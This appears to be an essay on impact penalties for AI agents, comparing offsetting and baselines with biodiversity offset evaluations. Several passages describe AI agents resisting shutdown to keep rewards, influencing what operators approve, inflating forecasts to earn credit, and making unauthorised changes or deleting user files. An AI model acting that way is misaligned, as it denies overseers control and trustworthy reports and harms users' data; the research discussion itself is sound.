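If r is the reward per step and p the penalty per step, an agent that keeps the vase whole for k steps scores k(r − p). Its best option is to keep the vase whole for all seven steps if r is larger than p, and never to touch it if r is smaller. Rescuing the vase and then destroying it is never the best option. The designer does have to set r high enough, however. Spreading the original single point over seven steps makes r about 0.14, which is less than the penalty of 0.2, so the agent lets the vase break.

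The shopping robot keeps its reason to shut the front door, since an open door earns nothing.

The town example shows a limit of this method. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 points for each patient alive at the end of the year. Killing the patients would then reduce its score to zero. But the reward protects only the patients, so if the designer counts only total deaths, the agent scores 40 for curing the patients and stopping, and 50 for curing them and killing 100 other people. A state-based reward therefore stops the agent from reversing its result, but preventing it from compensating elsewhere requires a better description of the world.

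Krakovna's other method is for tasks where the designer can't give reward continuously. The agent gets its reward once, and at that moment the inaction baseline restarts from the current state. On the conveyor belt, the agent lifts the vase, receiving a penalty of 0.2 for that step and a reward of 1. The vase is intact in the new baseline, so keeping it intact adds no further penalty, and the total is 0.8. Putting it back on the belt breaks it and adds a penalty of 0.2 on each of the six remaining steps, for a total of −0.4.

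Restarting the baseline at each reward requires that the agent receive rewards only when it has achieved something the designer wants to keep. Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up training, and each of those would restart the baseline too early. Krakovna also noted that the penalty still needs an inaction rollout at each restart and at the end. Otherwise an agent could start a delayed harm and collect its reward, and the new baseline would include the harm.

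Restarting the baseline works badly when the agent can't clean up until after it gets its reward. A robot might stand on a ladder in the hall to change a light bulb. The reward arrives when the light comes on, with the ladder still up, so the new baseline includes the ladder. If the penalty counts every difference from that baseline, the robot loses points for putting the ladder away. With a state-based reward and an ordinary initial inaction baseline, the robot would instead lose points on every step until it put the ladder away.

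### Three objections, tested on three tasks

Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to rewarding the agent for every state in which the task is done. One is that those states may have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them. Suppose a robot can pump out a flooded cellar. It earns r points for each hour the cellar is dry and loses p points per hour for each fact that differs from the baseline. If the water can only go into the neighbour's garden, two facts differ: the cellar is dry and the garden is flooded. The robot then scores r − 2p per hour. With r = 1 and p = 0.2, that is 0.6 points per hour, so it scores more by flooding the garden than by doing nothing.

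The designer can stop this by setting r below 2p, but r must also be above p or the robot won't pump even when there is a harmless drain. A reward of 0.3 would work here. If damage to the garden counted only a tenth as much as a dry cellar, the designer would have to choose r between 0.2 and 0.22. The difficulty arises only when there is no harmless way to do the job, because a robot that can use either the drain or the garden uses the drain at any r that makes it pump at all.

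Another objection is that many tasks have no finished state. A self-driving taxi is rewarded for each passenger it delivers, but the passenger then walks away, leaving no lasting condition for the designer to reward. Restarting the baseline after each delivery seems more suitable, but it removes the taxi's reason to undo effects from earlier trips. If the taxi opened a farm gate on one trip and left it open, the open gate becomes part of the baseline once the passenger is delivered, and the taxi has no reason to go back and close it. The more often the agent is rewarded, the less time it has in which undoing an effect would benefit it. If it is rewarded at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline.

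The remaining objection is that an agent with continuing rewards has a reason to resist being switched off. On the conveyor belt, the agent that keeps the vase gains 0.8 points per step. If its operator switches it off after the third step and the rewards stop, it would lose 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 points, so it would accept any smaller penalty to stay on. An agent rewarded once, with a restarted baseline, would lose nothing by being switched off.

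Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was "still an unsolved problem" and called for a new baseline, which they suggested basing on a *causal graph*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The designer finds the task's goal in the graph and marks everything downstream of it. The agent may then undo its other effects but may not interfere with the marked ones. In the vase example, the goal is to get the vase off the belt, and the marked effect is that it stays whole. In the shopping example, the front door isn't downstream of the goal, so the robot may shut it.

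A causal graph would also help with the pink cars, since the nanomachines spread because of the paint the AI chose and would do so whether or not any car turned pink. It helps less with the nuclear plant. A reactor's fuel stays hot after shutdown, and if the cooling pumps ran on the plant's own electricity, the fuel may overheat because the reactor is off. The release of radioactivity would then be a result of achieving the goal, so the agent would have to let it happen. The method also needs an accurate graph, and Lindner and colleagues had no version for tasks without a goal state.

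In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri found a similar gap in relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method. None of the three distinguishes large effects people would welcome from those they wouldn't. Schimpf and Fluri reasoned from how the methods work and ran no experiments.

### Is the stepwise baseline inconsistent over time?

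Critics also say the stepwise baseline makes agents inconsistent over time, meaning that an agent would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. In a 2020 example from Stuart Armstrong, a robot earns its task reward by reaching a blue button. Its penalty is attainable utility preservation with one extra reward function, which gives reward for reaching a red button. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. If the discount is 0.9 per step, for example, the red button is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.48 to the robot from seven squares away and 0.9³ = 0.73 from three squares away. The robot loses points for walking past the red button because doing so changes what the robot could achieve.

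Now suppose the red button lies to the south and the robot can block itself from moving south for a while. It incurs a single penalty for the lost ability, then takes the short route with no further penalty. It never planned to go south, so the block doesn't get in its way. It takes the same path and has the same effects on the room as it would have without the block.

*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) argues that an agent has a reason to restrict its own options when its penalty depends on the best it could do with its available actions. Such a penalty changes when the agent's options change, whichever of the three baselines the designer uses. Restarting the comparison at every step is therefore not the cause, so the problem doesn't count in favour of initial inaction or of allowing offsetting. A penalty that depends only on states, such as one that checks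 whether the door is shut, is an ordinary reward function and gives the agent no reason to restrict its own options.

Armstrong qualified this by noting that a designer can describe the self-imposed limit as a new state of the world, in which the robot tries to go south and stays where it is. The agent is then formally consistent but still has the same reason to put itself in that state. A reader suggested calculating the penalty as if the agent had kept all its options, although this requires a calculation that the agent can't influence.

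### Asking people and following instructions

Later researchers have mostly tried to get the distinction from people. None of their methods reliably separates task effects from instrumental effects, though some of them work when a person specifies the distinction in advance.

Lindner and colleagues describe work by Shun Zhang and others in which the agent asks an overseer which features of the environment it may change, choosing the questions it will learn most from. They suggest that a high impact score could prompt the agent to ask for feedback, instead of subtracting points as a standard penalty would. Yudkowsky described a similar fallback, in which the AI would show its operators the predicted consequences of a plan in order of size, and they would approve the ones they wanted. For a cancer cure, they might approve a larger population and lower hospital incomes, and the AI would minimise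 all other effects. Yudkowsky warned that the AI might then try to influence what its operators approve.

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to infer people's preferences from how they have arranged their surroundings, without asking them. A robot could plausibly learn this way that people keep their front doors shut, but it's less clear what an agent would learn about the consequences of a cure that doesn't exist yet.

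For language-model agents, *Task Success Is Not Enough* used something close to a list of approved consequences, which the researchers wrote for each office task separately from its goal. Three people who hadn't worked on the benchmark judged a sample of changes. In some cases they reached no majority. Where a clear majority agreed, it matched the list in 72 of 78 cases, so the boundary in this kind of work seems fairly uncontroversial once someone has drawn it.

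The models were less reliable at asking for clarification when they needed it. Despite instructions to ask if a task was ambiguous, they made a change without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks, ranging from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. In a follow-up on 115 tasks, a policy of confirming changes before making them reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% in three models, but also lowered the share of tasks in which they met the goal by 13–17 percentage points.

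Coding agents also depend heavily on an explicit boundary. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often agents took actions that users hadn't asked for on harmless programming tasks. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers the experiment, Claude Code took such actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. *Overeager Coding Agents* cautions that an agent with a written boundary may only be matching its actions to the text, without working out for itself what the task covers.

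Those two benchmarks test whether an agent makes unwanted changes, and an agent could pass both without undoing anything. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) comes closer to testing what an agent should undo. In it, 16 models attempted 205 simulated phone tasks with requirements that the user hadn't stated. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. One common failure was to change a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. Someone who silences a phone for a meeting probably wants it to ring again afterwards, but a user who turns off an app's notifications probably wants them to stay off. The models had to work this out from context because they couldn't ask.

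A general instruction to tidy up can cause further harm. In tests of agents that operate a computer, *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) found that phrases such as "clean up" and "only the final version" led agents to delete or overwrite the user's source files.

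## Compare the repair with what would have happened anyway

Suppose a robot leaves the front door open, then comes back and shuts it five minutes before the householder would have. The robot deserves credit only for sparing the house five minutes of draught. Offset policies apply the same principle, called *additionality*, under which a gain counts only if it would not have happened without the offset. Checking this requires a *counterfactual*, an account of what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe it, so regulators forecast it and researchers estimate it from similar places without an offset.

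The counterfactual matters most for an *averted-loss offset*, in which a developer protects existing habitat and claims the prevented loss as a gain. Protecting a wood doesn't immediately change it, so the entire gain is the difference between its future with protection and its future without it.

### The arithmetic of averted loss

Maseyk, Maron and colleagues (2020), in *Improving averted loss estimates for better biodiversity outcomes from offset exchanges*, give the formula

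gain = (P_without − P_with) × A

where A is the area of the site, P_without is the probability of losing it over some period without the offset, and P_with is the probability of losing it despite the offset. Suppose a developer protects 1,000 hectares of woodland in a district said to be losing 1% of its woodland a year. Over ten years the expected loss without protection is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If protection is perfect, the developer can claim about 96 hectares, and may clear 96 hectares somewhere else.

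If the true rate of loss is 0.1% a year, ten years of protection saves about 1% of the site (1 − 0.999¹⁰), or about 10 hectares. The district ends the decade 86 hectares short, even though the developer has kept every promise and the protected wood is in perfect condition. At that rate, the offset would need about a century to save 96 hectares.

An assumed loss rate of 1% a year would be high for Australia, where much of the evidence comes from. Maseyk and colleagues used satellite data to calculate forest loss between 2005 and 2014 in every local government area, and the highest average was below 1% a year. They think people overestimate the risk partly because losing a rare habitat would be so bad and partly because they remember recent clearing nearby. Developers also pay for smaller offsets when the estimate is high. Many policies don't state the rate they assume, so nobody can check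 it.

The forecast should leave out losses that the rules require someone to offset, even when those losses are likely. If only a housebuilder would want to clear a particular wood, and housebuilders in that district must offset whatever they clear, then losing the wood would require an equal gain elsewhere. Protecting it therefore adds nothing to the district's total, and Maseyk and colleagues set its probability of loss to zero for this purpose.

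Some schemes don't use a forecast. An accounting tool for New Zealand's Department of Conservation assumes that habitat will stay as it is, so a developer gets no credit for protecting it and has to improve something instead. The drawback is that protection gets no credit even when it prevents a loss that would otherwise have happened.

### One offset, three verdicts

Even a regulator with a perfect forecast has to decide what to compare the result with. Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014), in *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, modelled a region over 100 years in which development steadily removed habitat. They generously assumed that each offset immediately created as much habitat as the development destroyed, and that managers then kept it constant for ever. The rest of the region's habitat declined, stayed stable or increased by itself.

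In a simplified version with a single development, a region starts with 100 units of habitat, a developer destroys 20 of them, and an offset creates 20 new units that never change. The other 80 units may halve, stay the same or double.

| Background trend | Final habitat | Compared with the original 100 | Compared with no development | Compared with development and no offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
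| Halves | 60 | −40 | +10 | +20 |
| Stable | 100 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Doubles | 180 | +80 | −20 | +20 |

The developer does the same thing in each row. In the declining region, the offset replaces 20 units of habitat that would have shrunk to 10 with 20 that last, so the region ends up with more habitat than it would have had without the development, though still much less than it started with. In the growing region, the offset replaces 20 units that would have grown to 40 with 20 that don't grow. Habitat there increases by 80%, but it would have doubled without the development.

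Bull and colleagues found the same pattern of gains and losses in their full model. In the declining region, the offsets caught up with the original amount of habitat at year 100, but only because by then every piece of land was either built on or an offset. A review at year 50 would have found a loss.

They then simulated the expansion of Melbourne over native grassland, which weeds degrade even where nobody builds. The offsets in this simulation took time to mature. Across the whole landscape, the grassland's condition fell below its starting level, but after about 30 years it was better than it would have been without development. When the researchers counted only the land that developers had built on or used as offsets, they left out the decline everywhere else, and the same policy produced a gain over the starting condition from about year 20.

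The comparisons in the table correspond to baselines that an agent's designer can choose. The original 100 units are the starting-state baseline, and the region with no development is the initial inaction baseline. The region with development and no offset is the stepwise inaction baseline at the moment of the repair, which takes the existing damage as given and measures only what one more action changes.

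That last comparison is the right one for additionality because it isolates what the repair adds, but it doesn't measure whether the repair is sufficient. An offset of a single unit would score +1, and Bull and colleagues point out that any effort at all counts as a net gain by this comparison. A designer therefore needs to know both what the repair adds and how much damage it has to make up for.

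### Victoria and the landowners who volunteer

*On track to achieve no net loss of forest* (Devenish, Desbureaux and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2019 researchers had evaluated fewer than 0.05% of the world's forest offsets, none with robust methods. *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* (zu Ermgassen, Devenish and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most careful evaluations since then. It covers the Australian state of Victoria, where landowners can sell credits to people who clear native vegetation. The researchers used satellite images to track tree and shrub cover until 2018 on 196 offset sites registered between 2006 and 2008. On 142 of the sites, totalling 2,702 hectares, woody vegetation already covered more than 95% of the land, so the offsets could affect its extent mainly by preventing losses. The other 54 sites, totalling 501 hectares, had room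 for regrowth.

The researchers used two comparisons to estimate what would have happened without the offsets. First, they matched each offset with an ordinary parcel of land, chosen from more than 364,000, that had similar rainfall, slope, soil, tree cover and distance from roads. This matching doesn't account for differences between owners. People who volunteer their land for conservation might never have cleared it anyway, a problem known as *self-selection bias*. So the researchers also compared the early offsets with 202 sites whose owners joined the scheme between 2017 and 2019. Those owners presumably had similar attitudes but had no offset agreement for nearly all of the study period.

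Neither comparison showed an effect of the averted-loss offsets. Average cover rose by 0.2 percentage points on the offsets and fell by 1.3 points on the matched parcels, a difference that could have been due to chance. Even if it was real, it would come to only about 40 hectares over the decade. On the sites that would join later, cover rose by 0.1 points, nearly the same as on the offsets.

Over ten years, the regrowth sites gained 138 hectares more woody vegetation than matched parcels (95% confidence interval 95 to 180) and 74 hectares more than future offset sites (19 to 97). But the comparison with future offsets no longer showed a clear effect without the 12 early offsets on a single landholding. That landholding had burned completely in the Black Saturday fires of 2009, and burned woodland can grow back quickly whoever manages it.

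The smaller estimate fits the idea that conservation-minded owners account for part of the apparent benefit. It isn't proof, because the future sites differed from the early ones in size, location and tree cover, and their owners may have started protecting trees hoping to sell credits later.

Vegetation increased on the offsets, but it was recovering across Victoria after a long drought ended in 2010, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the scheme look successful. The authorities had permitted 245 hectares of clearing in 2006–07 alone, more than the highest estimate of what these offsets added in ten years. That figure includes grassland, and the satellite images couldn't show whether the condition of the vegetation had improved, so zu Ermgassen and colleagues concluded only that a net gain was unlikely.

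The scheme's scoring contributed to the problem. It gave landowners some credits for how they had managed the land before they joined, which by definition added nothing. It also gave more credits for keeping vegetation than for regrowing it, though regrowth was more likely to be a gain that would not have happened anyway. *Evaluation of averted loss gains under Victorian biodiversity offset policy* (2024) examined five exchanges that Victoria permitted in 2019 and 2020, after reforms to the policy. It found that the official figures for averted loss were probably between 3 and 240 times too high.

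### New South Wales, American wetlands and California

New South Wales overestimated how much vegetation would be lost without its biodiversity offsets. Gibbons, Macintosh and colleagues (2018), in *Outcomes from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting*, found that the state had approved the clearing of 21,928 hectares of native vegetation in exchange for 83,459 hectares of offsets, and that 82% of the offset area came from averting losses. The policy assumed that this vegetation would otherwise disappear at 0.50% a year, but the actual rate was 0.13%, according to a presentation by Gibbons (2017), *Lessons from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting in New South Wales*. At the actual rate, protecting those roughly 68,000 hectares would save about 90 hectares in the first year, rather than about 340. Gibbons and colleagues estimated that the offsets would take 146 years to balance the clearing.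 They used a regional rate of loss, without matched controls, so the estimate doesn't allow for landowners who volunteered land that was safer than average.

The state has since replaced that policy, but its offsets still depend heavily on predictions. Gordon, Curtsdotter and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,395 assessments from 2017 to 2023 in *Five years of offsetting native vegetation*. Active restoration, such as planting, made up less than 20% of the offset area and 7% of the credits. Most of the rest was vegetation in moderate condition whose owners promised to control threats to it. The data weren't good enough for the researchers to judge individual trades, but they thought the programme as a whole was unlikely to achieve no net loss.

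American wetland banks mostly create or improve wetland, and their gains do seem to be additional. In *Evaluation of Wetland Area Gains and Losses*, Inkinen, Coria and colleagues (2023) compared 400 banks with 141 sites whose owners had applied to open a bank and then withdrawn, often because of a property dispute or the possible effects on neighbours' land. Both groups of owners had wanted to take part, so the comparison deals with self-selection much as the future offsets did in Victoria. Most of the new wetland would not have appeared without the banks.

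A repair can be entirely additional and still be too small to make up for the damage. The programme probably still loses wetland overall. According to zu Ermgassen and colleagues, an earlier version of the work put the average loss at 1,600 acres (about 650 hectares) a year. Where farmland is scarce, banks tend to earn credits by improving existing wetlands. When a developer uses those credits to fill in a wetland, the total area shrinks.

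In California, companies can earn credits by setting aside land as conservation banks for threatened species. *Quantifying habitat losses and gains made by U.S. Species Conservation Banks* (Sonter, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in 59 of these banks with changes on similar land elsewhere. The banks prevented some habitat losses, but they also prevented larger gains, because natural habitat was expanding on comparable land outside the banks. The researchers warned that banks could crowd out other conservation programmes. Most of the banks had no explicit goal of no net loss, so this isn't quite a failure to meet their target, but it shows that a repair can leave things worse than they would have been without it.

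### The mine at Ambatovy

The best result for averted loss comes from Ambatovy, a nickel and cobalt mine in the rainforest of eastern Madagascar. The mine destroyed or badly degraded 2,064 hectares of forest. To compensate, the company paid to protect four areas totalling 28,740 hectares, where small farmers were clearing forest to grow crops. Devenish and colleagues divided the region into squares 30 metres across and matched squares inside the protected areas with squares elsewhere that faced similar pressures.

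By January 2020, they estimated, the offsets had prevented 1,644 hectares of deforestation, or 79% of what the mine had destroyed. At the recent rate of about 265 hectares a year, the offsets would have made up the rest by the end of 2021. The 95% confidence interval runs from 674 to 3,122 hectares, which would put the date anywhere between 2018 and 2033. But the researchers repeated the matching in 116 ways, and 106 of them also showed a significant reduction in deforestation. They found no sign that farmers had moved their clearing to land up to 10 kilometres outside the boundaries.

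Nearly all the benefit came from one of the four areas, Ankerana, where protection cut deforestation by 96%. Another area, Torotorofotsy, showed no significant effect.

Several reasons for the success would be hard to reproduce. As zu Ermgassen and colleagues note, Ambatovy was a single, well-funded project with lenders to satisfy and its own method of calculating losses and gains, whereas state-wide schemes apply simple standard rules to thousands of sites. Most importantly, the forest really was disappearing, and the researchers acknowledged in a statement from Bangor University that the approach only makes sense where deforestation is continuing around the offsets.

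Ambatovy was also cautious in its accounting. Its forecast of deforestation without the offsets was lower than the rate Devenish and colleagues later estimated. A developer who uses the background rate of loss to calculate the gain from offsets could also use it to reduce the damage it counts, but Ambatovy took responsibility for all 2,064 hectares at the mine, although some of that forest might have disappeared anyway.

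The estimate may make the offsets look better than they were, because the mine itself may have increased deforestation on the comparison land. The mine employs about 9,000 people, many of whom moved to the region and needed food, charcoal and firewood, and it is hard to rule out that their arrival led to more clearing there.

The contrast between Ambatovy and Australia suggests that averted-loss offsets can work when the threat is large and somebody has measured it. The main problem in New South Wales was that the policy credited landowners for averting a threat nearly four times larger than the real one.

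### Refunding damage and paying for improvement

A regulator issues credits for each repair, so it has to estimate what each repair adds. An ordinary impact penalty has no separate credit for repairs. It is calculated from the actual state of the world, which avoids much of this problem.

The shopping robot loses 3 points if the front door is open when the designer scores the house. If the householder is going to shut the door before then, going back to shut it earns the robot nothing, because it would avoid the penalty anyway. If nobody else will shut the door, going back earns 3 points. In both cases the robot gains only the difference its repair makes to the score. A designer who instead gave the robot 3 points for every door it shut would reward it even when the householder was about to shut the door, as Victoria paid landowners for trees that were never in danger.

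The penalty also can't fall below zero, because the distance d between the actual state and the baseline can't be negative, so a repair can at most stop the penalty. To reward an agent for making the world better than the baseline, a designer would need a signed measure, which subtracts points when the world is worse than the baseline and adds points when it is better. The table shows how the main designs treat an agent that repairs its own damage and an agent that prevents a loss that someone or something else would have caused.

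| Impact measure | The agent repairs its own damage | The agent prevents someone else's damage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | Charge stops | Avoids a charge |
| Initial inaction baseline, counting all differences | Charge stops | Loses points |
| Initial inaction baseline, counting only losses | Charge stops | No effect |
| Stepwise inaction baseline, counting all differences | No refund, and usually a further charge | Loses points |
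| Stepwise inaction baseline, counting only losses | No refund | No effect |
| Signed measure, initial inaction baseline | Charge stops | Earns points |

*All's Well That Ends Well* gives the agent points back when it moves closer to the baseline. The agent starts at the baseline, so over an episode it can only recover points it has already lost.

Relative reachability is even stricter, because it counts losses state by state and ignores gains. An agent that breaks a vase and unlocks a useful room therefore receives the full penalty for the vase.

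Two designs do give the agent a reason to avert losses it didn't cause. With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized for whatever goes wrong in the house, so it can break one vase, save another from the wind and score the same as if it had done nothing. This is an averted-loss offset, but it needs no forecast because the score depends on how many vases are actually whole. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 reward for keeping future tasks possible has a similar effect. Both designs can also make the agent interfere, as in the sushi restaurant example.

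### Who supplies the forecast

A signed measure with an inaction baseline has the same weakness as the Australian schemes. Suppose a robot breaks a vase and loses 3 points. It then shuts a window and reports a 90% chance that the wind would have blown over another vase. The designer adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, so the robot's net loss is only 0.3. If the true chance was 1%, shutting the window should have earned only 0.03 points. Ten such windows would earn the robot 27 points, enough to cancel the penalty for breaking nine vases. If the measure only refunds damage, the robot can't build up such a surplus, however bad the forecast.

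In a gridworld, the forecast comes from the designer's simulator and is always right. Outside a gridworld, it would probably come from a model that the agent learned from its own experience. Even an honest agent could then overestimate how much damage it prevents. Suppose its forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, and it considers a thousand ways to prevent damage. If it picks the ten with the largest predicted benefit, it will tend to pick cases where the forecast was too high. An agent that could influence the forecast might also inflate it deliberately.

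Measures that only stop penalizing the agent also depend on the forecast if they use initial inaction as the baseline. When the model predicts that a vase would have fallen over and broken anyway, the agent gets no penalty for breaking it. The designer can reduce this risk by following Ambatovy's example and applying the full penalty for the vase unless there is good evidence that it was about to break. The penalty would sometimes be too high, but the agent would no longer escape one for real damage because of a mistaken forecast.

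The land evaluations also suggest a way to check what an agent's repairs add. An agent that restarts stalled jobs on a company's servers may choose jobs that look likely to recover anyway, just as the owners of safe woodland were the ones who volunteered it. Comparing its jobs with all the others would then overstate its effect. A better test is to have the agent list 100 jobs it would restart, then let it restart only 50 of them, chosen at random. If 45 of those recover and 40 of the other 50 recover by themselves, the agent has added about 5 recoveries.

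Such a test works only if the damage can acceptably be left alone for a while and there are enough similar cases to compare. The agent must also not affect the comparison cases. If its restarts slow down the other servers, the jobs it didn't restart will do worse, and its repairs will look more useful than they are. Something similar might have happened with the forest around Ambatovy.

Regulators have forecast averted losses badly, so a designer should let an impact measure lower the penalty when the agent repairs its own damage, but never give credit for improvements beyond that. The measure then gives the agent no reason to prevent harm from other causes, even when the threat is as real as it was in Madagascar. A designer who wants the agent to prevent a particular harm can include that in the task reward. As long as the impact penalty is large enough to outweigh this reward, preventing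 the harm won't make up for damage the agent causes elsewhere.

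## Decide what counts as an equivalent repair

A repair can be worth less than what the agent destroyed, even if nobody else would have made that repair. To compare the two, a regulator or designer needs a common unit, and the agent can destroy anything that unit leaves out without penalty. For example, if a robot's penalty depends only on the number of books on the shelves, it can replace a signed first edition with a paperback thriller and not be penalized.

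Full reversal avoids the problem, because nobody has to judge what the first edition was worth if the robot puts it back. Compensation always requires such a judgement, and so does partial reversal, as when a drained wetland holds water again but stores less carbon than it used to.

### Area, habitat hectares and England's units

The simplest unit is area. A developer who clears a hectare of woodland restores or protects a hectare somewhere else. This is easy to check, but it treats a hectare of ancient forest and a hectare of saplings as equal.

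Victoria's regulators developed *habitat hectares*, a measure calculated by multiplying a site's area by a score for its condition. An assessor compares the site with the natural state of the same vegetation and adds up points for features such as large trees. If a site in its natural state scores 1, ten hectares that score 0.4 are worth 4 habitat hectares.

Adding the points lets one feature compensate for another. *Precision, Applicability, and Economic Implications* (Kangas, Kullberg and colleagues, 2021) compares this method with a Finnish index that multiplies the features. The paper's version of the index measures dead wood, broad-leaved trees and large trees, each as a fraction of its natural level. A natural forest of this kind has about 20 large trees per hectare, so a forest with 10 scores 0.5 for them.

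A simpler case has two equally important features, old trees and undergrowth. A developer destroys a hectare that scores 0.8 for both. The offset is on land that scores 0.2 for both, where the owner can raise the undergrowth to 0.8 but can't produce old trees. The additive method averages the two scores, so the offset land improves from 0.2 to 0.5. The multiplicative method multiplies them, so it improves from 0.04 to 0.16.

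| Unit | Loss from the developed hectare | Gain per hectare of offset | Offset required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1 | 1 | 1 hectare |
| Condition, features added | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 hectares |
| Condition, features multiplied | 0.64 | 0.12 | 5.3 hectares |

Multiplying doubles the land required because the shortage of old trees reduces the value of the new undergrowth. Kangas and colleagues found a similar tendency when they randomly paired 50,000 development and offset sites. Where an offset had to be larger than the development, multiplying usually made it larger still. But even a 5.3-hectare offset adds no old trees, so the developer pays more without replacing the ones that were lost.

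England's *biodiversity units* are easier to calculate. Duffus, Atkins and colleagues (2025), in *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*, give the formula:

units = hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness reflects how rare and important the type of habitat is, and is scored 2 (low), 4 (medium), 6 (high) or 8 (very high). Condition is scored 1 (poor), 2 (moderate) or 3 (good). Strategic significance can add as much as 15% for land that serves local priorities for nature. Without that addition, one hectare of medium distinctiveness in good condition is worth 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 units, and two hectares of high distinctiveness in poor condition are worth the same (2 × 6 × 1). The scores are too coarse to show small changes, a weakness that Kangas and colleagues noted in the pilot version. For example, a meadow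 can lose some of its flowers but still count as "moderate" and keep all its units.

None of these units is based on a count of animals. Using them assumes that good habitat contains plenty of wildlife, and Duffus and colleagues tested that assumption on farmland and grassland in southern England. They set pitfall traps on 14 parcels in 2022 and 22 more in 2023, counted the beetles, spiders and other ground invertebrates, and identified many of the species from their DNA. They found no reliable relationship between a parcel's score and the number of animals or species in it. Nationally scarce species turned up about as often on low-scoring land as on high-scoring land. With so few parcels, the researchers could have missed a weak relationship, but invertebrate communities varied widely even among parcels of the same type and condition.

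The units track plants better. *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) compared scores with long-term records from 24 sites. Each additional unit was associated with about 1% more plant species, and most other plant measures also correlated with the score. No measure of birds or butterflies did, although only eight sites had bird records and 13 had butterfly records. The score probably tracks plants best because assessors identify a habitat largely from its plants. Marshall and colleagues expect England's required 10% gain to bring small benefits for plants and negligible ones for birds and butterflies, unless developers also manage the land for particular species.

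### Like-for-like rules and the Hume Highway nest boxes

A regulator can limit the damage from a poor unit of measurement by restricting what developers may trade. Under a *like-for-like* rule, a developer who destroys grassland has to provide grassland and can't substitute a pond. The rule splits one currency into several that can't be exchanged for each other. *A Policy Analysis of Biodiversity Offsetting* (2025) lists "like-for-like or better" among the principles of international best practice.

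Someone still has to decide how finely the rule divides habitat. If it applied separately to old trees and undergrowth, the developer in the example above would have to replace the old trees and probably couldn't. Under a broad rule ("woodland for woodland"), the trade would be allowed and the old trees would be lost. Letting developers substitute a "better" habitat gives them more options, but then someone has to rank habitats, which is a value judgement.

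In practice, people often decide what counts as an equivalent repair by bargaining. *'Old wine in a new bottle'* (2022) reports that environmental practitioners in Uganda said nobody could achieve true equivalence and that the parties negotiated over what to restore or conserve instead. *"Biodiversity Offsetting" in Uganda's Protected Areas* (2024) describes a forest offset whose designers made no attempt to match the lost site's species, structure or functions.

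A replacement can also be like-for-like on paper and still fail. When the New South Wales government widened the Hume Highway, which links Sydney and Melbourne, contractors felled trees with an estimated 587 hollows. Three threatened species use such hollows: two birds, the superb parrot and the brown treecreeper, and a marsupial, the squirrel glider. To compensate, the road authority had 587 nest boxes put up in nearby woodland, one for each hollow.

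Lindenmayer, Crane and colleagues (2017), in *The anatomy of a failed offset*, monitored 324 of the boxes between 2010 and 2013. The rest were unsafe to inspect, some because they were too close to the road. In 2,485 checks, the researchers never found a superb parrot using a box. They recorded the brown treecreeper twice and the squirrel glider seven times.

| Species | Use of natural hollows elsewhere in the region | Highest use of accessible boxes in any survey |
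|---|---|---|
| Superb parrot | 4.7% of hollow-bearing trees | 0% |
| Squirrel glider | about 10% of large old hollow-bearing trees in its range | 2.1% |
| Brown treecreeper | no comparable data | 0.76% |

The main occupants of the boxes were common native animals, such as brushtail possums, along with feral honeybees and black rats. Black rats are pests in this landscape, so the boxes may have done some harm. Counting only occupied boxes would have made the scheme seem to be working, because in each survey between 45% and 65% of them contained an animal or signs of one.

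Regulators often deal with inferior replacements by setting a *multiplier*, the amount of replacement required for each unit destroyed. Lindenmayer and colleagues estimated that squirrel gliders would need at least five boxes for every lost hollow. No multiplier would have helped the superb parrot, because the boxes didn't replace any of its lost hollows. The offset also replaced only hollows. Squirrel gliders and brown treecreepers also forage in large old trees, and the scheme didn't count the loss of that foraging habitat.

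The comparison with natural hollows is imperfect because Lindenmayer and colleagues couldn't obtain the surveys of the felled trees and relied on studies of hollows elsewhere. Squirrel gliders have readily used nest boxes at other sites, and poor installation may explain some of the difference. The road authority had nevertheless met the terms of its approval, which required it to install the boxes but not to show that the threatened species used them. Lindenmayer and colleagues recommend treating hollow-bearing trees as "red flag" features, which developers should avoid destroying until somebody demonstrates a replacement that works.

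### How well replacements have matched what was lost

The nest boxes are one of the cases in *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* (zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues, 2019). The reviewers searched 15,715 articles and found only 32 studies that reported what actually happened after an offset or a no-net-loss policy. The studies covered 48 policies and individual offsets. Of these, 17 achieved no net loss, 15 did not, and eight succeeded on only some measures. The remaining eight had data only on whether developers had complied with their permits.

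All but one of the successes involved wetlands, and many depended on the unit of measurement. The seven evaluations of whole offset programmes that reported no net loss all measured it by area. If a regulator requires two hectares of new wetland for each one destroyed and the developer builds only one and a half, wetland area still increases, even if the new wetland supports less wildlife than the old one.

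Offsets with high multipliers succeeded more often. Among projects that created or restored habitat, seven of the 11 that provided more land than the development had used met every target the researchers could check, compared with two of the 12 that provided no extra land. But many of the measures rose automatically with area, so zu Ermgassen and colleagues couldn't tell whether larger offsets had replaced the lost wildlife or had only contained more land.

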